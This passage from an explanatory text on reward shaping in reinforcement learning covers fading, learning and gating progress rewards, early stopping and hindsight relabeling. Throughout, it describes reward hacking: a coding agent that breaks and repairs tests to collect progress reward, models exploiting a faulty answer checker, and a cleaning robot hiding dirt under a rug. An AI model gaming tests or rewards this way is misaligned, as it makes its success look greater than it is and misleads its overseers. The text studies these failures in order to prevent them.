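To find out whether a progress reward helps, a designer needs a control trained on the same tasks with only the terminal reward. In the video-editing study mentioned earlier, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, agents with a fixed-weight process reward did worse than the control on three of the four types of task. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards changes with the algorithm and its settings, so it's safer to repeat the comparison with more than one algorithm and group of settings.

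Knox also recommends keeping the shaping reward in a separate function and plotting the true return alongside the shaped one. Here is an example with invented numbers. A coding agent gets 1 for finishing its task and 0.1 each time a failing test starts to pass, even if the agent broke that test itself:

| Update | Success rate | Average progress reward | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
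| 100 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 25% | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 400 | 5% | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The total reward rises throughout, but after update 200 the agent succeeds less often because it spends more and more of its time breaking and repairing tests. A designer who kept the version with the highest total reward would end up with an agent worse than the untrained one.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a real training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

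The measure of success also has to be accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The checker's verdicts alone would have made the training look very successful, so someone has to check at least a sample of the answers by other means.

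### Withdrawing the reward

A designer can multiply the progress reward by a weight that falls to zero during training, so the learner gets help early and later trains on the terminal reward alone. *PhysEDA* (2026), which trains systems to lay out electronic circuits, keeps the weight nearly constant for the first quarter of training and then lowers it smoothly. It lowers the weight even though its shaping is potential-based, because a strong shaping reward can still dominate the task's own reward in a training run of limited length.

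The best evidence for fading out a process reward comes from the longest type of video-editing task, which took the control agent more than 60 turns on average. The control agent scored 0.201, the agent with a fixed-weight process reward scored 0.239, and the agent whose process reward faded to zero scored 0.293. Fading the reward made much less difference on the three shorter types of task.

Withdrawing the reward restores the original objective but doesn't undo what the system has learned. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) likewise states that once its own fading bonus is gone, every policy's shaped return equals its true return, but earlier changes to the network remain. If an agent has learned to loop and never succeeds, the terminal reward gives it no signal to learn from. Withdrawing the reward too late can therefore leave the agent stuck, as happened with Wang's slow schedule,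 while withdrawing it too early can leave an inexperienced agent with no signal.

The right timing for withdrawing a progress reward is hard to know in advance. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) faced the same problem when fading out guidance from a teacher model. It tried several durations and found one that worked well on average, but that duration didn't work consistently across tasks. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) suggests that a sudden switch in rewards could shift the learner's value estimates enough to destabilize the policy, while a very slow one could waste computing time. A designer could begin the withdrawal when the success rate passes a chosen level instead of after a fixed number of training updates.

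### Learning the weight

The training program can also learn how much weight to give the extra reward. In the method of Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, the system trains on

true reward + z × extra reward

where z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. Training alternates between two steps. First the policy improves on this combined reward. Then the program estimates how a change in z would have altered the policy, and adjusts z in the direction that raises the true reward.

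Three versions of a method that learns how to weight an extra reward were tested on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, with 20 runs each. In one test the extra reward was harmful because it penalized the agent whenever the pole became straighter. Agents that received it at full weight did badly throughout. With continuous control of the cart, two of the three versions came close to 180 steps, about what PPO achieved without any extra reward, and the third reached 130. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a useful reward.

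In another test, the extra reward helped when the pole leaned right and hurt when it leaned left, and the state-specific weights did best. When the reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, a single learned weight worked better.

The method needs a second set of parameters, extra calculation at every update, and a true reward that varies between attempts. In the pole task, every fall brings a penalty of 1, and discounting makes the penalty smaller for a later fall, so even an untrained program's attempts get different scores. If every attempt earns 0, changing z has no measurable effect on the true reward, and the program can't learn which way to adjust it. Learned weights can correct a misleading progress reward, but they may not help a program that has yet to succeed.

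### Stopping early

A designer can also stop training before the progress reward does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why performance on the intended goal often rises before it falls. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides.

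For example, suppose a robot spends a fraction x of its time finishing tasks, a fraction y collecting progress rewards, and the rest idle. The true reward is x, but the training reward is x + 2y. If the robot starts idle, the training reward rises fastest when y grows twice as fast as x, so both rewards rise at first. At x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, the robot has no idle time left. After that, it can increase its training reward only by spending less time finishing tasks and more time collecting progress rewards, until x = 0 and y = 1. The training reward goes from 0 to 1.67 to 2, while the true reward goes from 0 to 0.33 and back to 0.

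The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the true reward and the training reward. Training stops when

gain in training reward per unit of distance moved < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

In the example, the angle is 63° and the steepest possible gain is √5, or about 2.24, so the threshold is 2.0. When the robot runs out of idle time, the gain falls to 0.71, so the rule stops training at the best point on this path. If the designer had assumed an angle of at most 15°, the threshold would have been 0.58, and training would have continued until the robot finished nothing.

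Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall. It also requires the visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large tasks.

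A more practical version is to save the system regularly and keep the copy that succeeds most often on held-out tasks. In the coding example, that would be the copy from update 200. This method has no theoretical guarantee and needs enough test attempts to tell the copies apart, but the designer doesn't have to guess an angle.

### Paying for progress only when the attempt succeeds

Another option is to give the extra reward only to successful attempts. *ReCode* (2025) rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if its program passes the tests. *Z-1* (2026), a method for training robots, gives faster successes a higher reward than slower ones and leaves the reward for failures unchanged. If the training reward rises while test accuracy falls, Verma recommends giving extra rewards only for correct answers.

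Early in training, this rule brings back the problem that progress rewards are meant to solve. When every attempt in a group fails, they all earn 0. The progress reward then has no effect until the agent succeeds without it, so the designer needs another way to get learning started, such as easier tasks or examples from a stronger model.

The rule can also cause trouble once the agent succeeds regularly, because group normalization magnifies tiny differences in the extra reward when every attempt in a group succeeds, just as it does when every attempt fails. *ReCode* treats this as a benefit, since the model can still learn from groups in which every program is correct. But *Z-1* gives the slowest attempt in such a group an advantage of zero and the faster ones positive advantages, so training never discourages a success for being slow.

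### Penalizing known exploits

A designer who knows how a system cheats might try penalizing that behavior. Osei's cleaning robot could earn reward without finishing the job by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never taking it to the bin. Picking up dirt is real progress, and the sensor rewarded it immediately.

A robot trained on the sensor's reward covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each covered unit and for still carrying dirt at the end of the attempt. A robot trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, with the same sensor score as the first robot.

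The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of correct deliveries. Both robots trained on a single layout.

Osei proves that in this environment

dirt removed from the sensor's view = dirt delivered + exploits penalized

The second robot's figures are 3 = 2 + 1. It never used the rug, so the remaining 1 must be a unit it picked up and never delivered, although the paper states that the robot no longer abandons dirt. Discounting may have weakened the penalty. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps later counts for slightly less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up dirt, so picking it up early and abandoning it still earns more than leaving it on the floor.

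The equation also implies that if a program ended each attempt after K exploits, deliveries could fall short of the sensor's count by at most K. Osei didn't test this version. The guarantee holds only if the designer knows every exploit in advance, which is realistic in a grid with six possible actions but much harder for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

### Learning without a progress reward

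Some methods help a system learn from a sparse reward without rewarding progress. One is hindsight relabeling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). Suppose a robot arm tries to push a block to point A but pushes it to point B. The training program stores the attempt a second time as if B had been the goal, with the full reward for success. The arm learns how to push a block to B, and after enough attempts it may learn to push one anywhere, including A.

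Relabeling a failed attempt with the result it reached requires a system that takes the goal as an input, a program that can check whether an attempt reached any goal, and a learning method that can use relabeled attempts. The accidental results also have to be useful goals. Every point on a table is a reasonable place for a block, but a failed proof usually doesn't prove another interesting theorem.

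A curriculum starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. In the ten-link chain from earlier, the designer could start the learner at the last link until it finds the right move, then one link further back, and so on, so that it faces only one unfamiliar choice at a time. If the learner repeats any move that has led to the reward, and returns to the current starting link after a mistake, it learns the whole chain in an average of 65 moves, the same as with the progress reward.

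But the designer must be able to start the system close to the goal or find easier tasks that teach the right skills. The Manufactoria model learned from one set of practice puzzles but not from another equally difficult set. The easy tasks can also teach a proxy goal if they all share a marker, such as cheese that is always in the corner.

With a large collection of tasks, the training program can instead keep choosing those that the system solves some of the time. Groups of attempts at these tasks are more likely to contain both successes and failures, so fewer groups are wasted. The program has to keep re-estimating the success rate on each task as the system improves, which takes extra attempts. The collection also needs tasks at every level of difficulty, because the system will have nothing suitable to practice on if there is a gap between the tasks it can solve and the next hardest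 ones.
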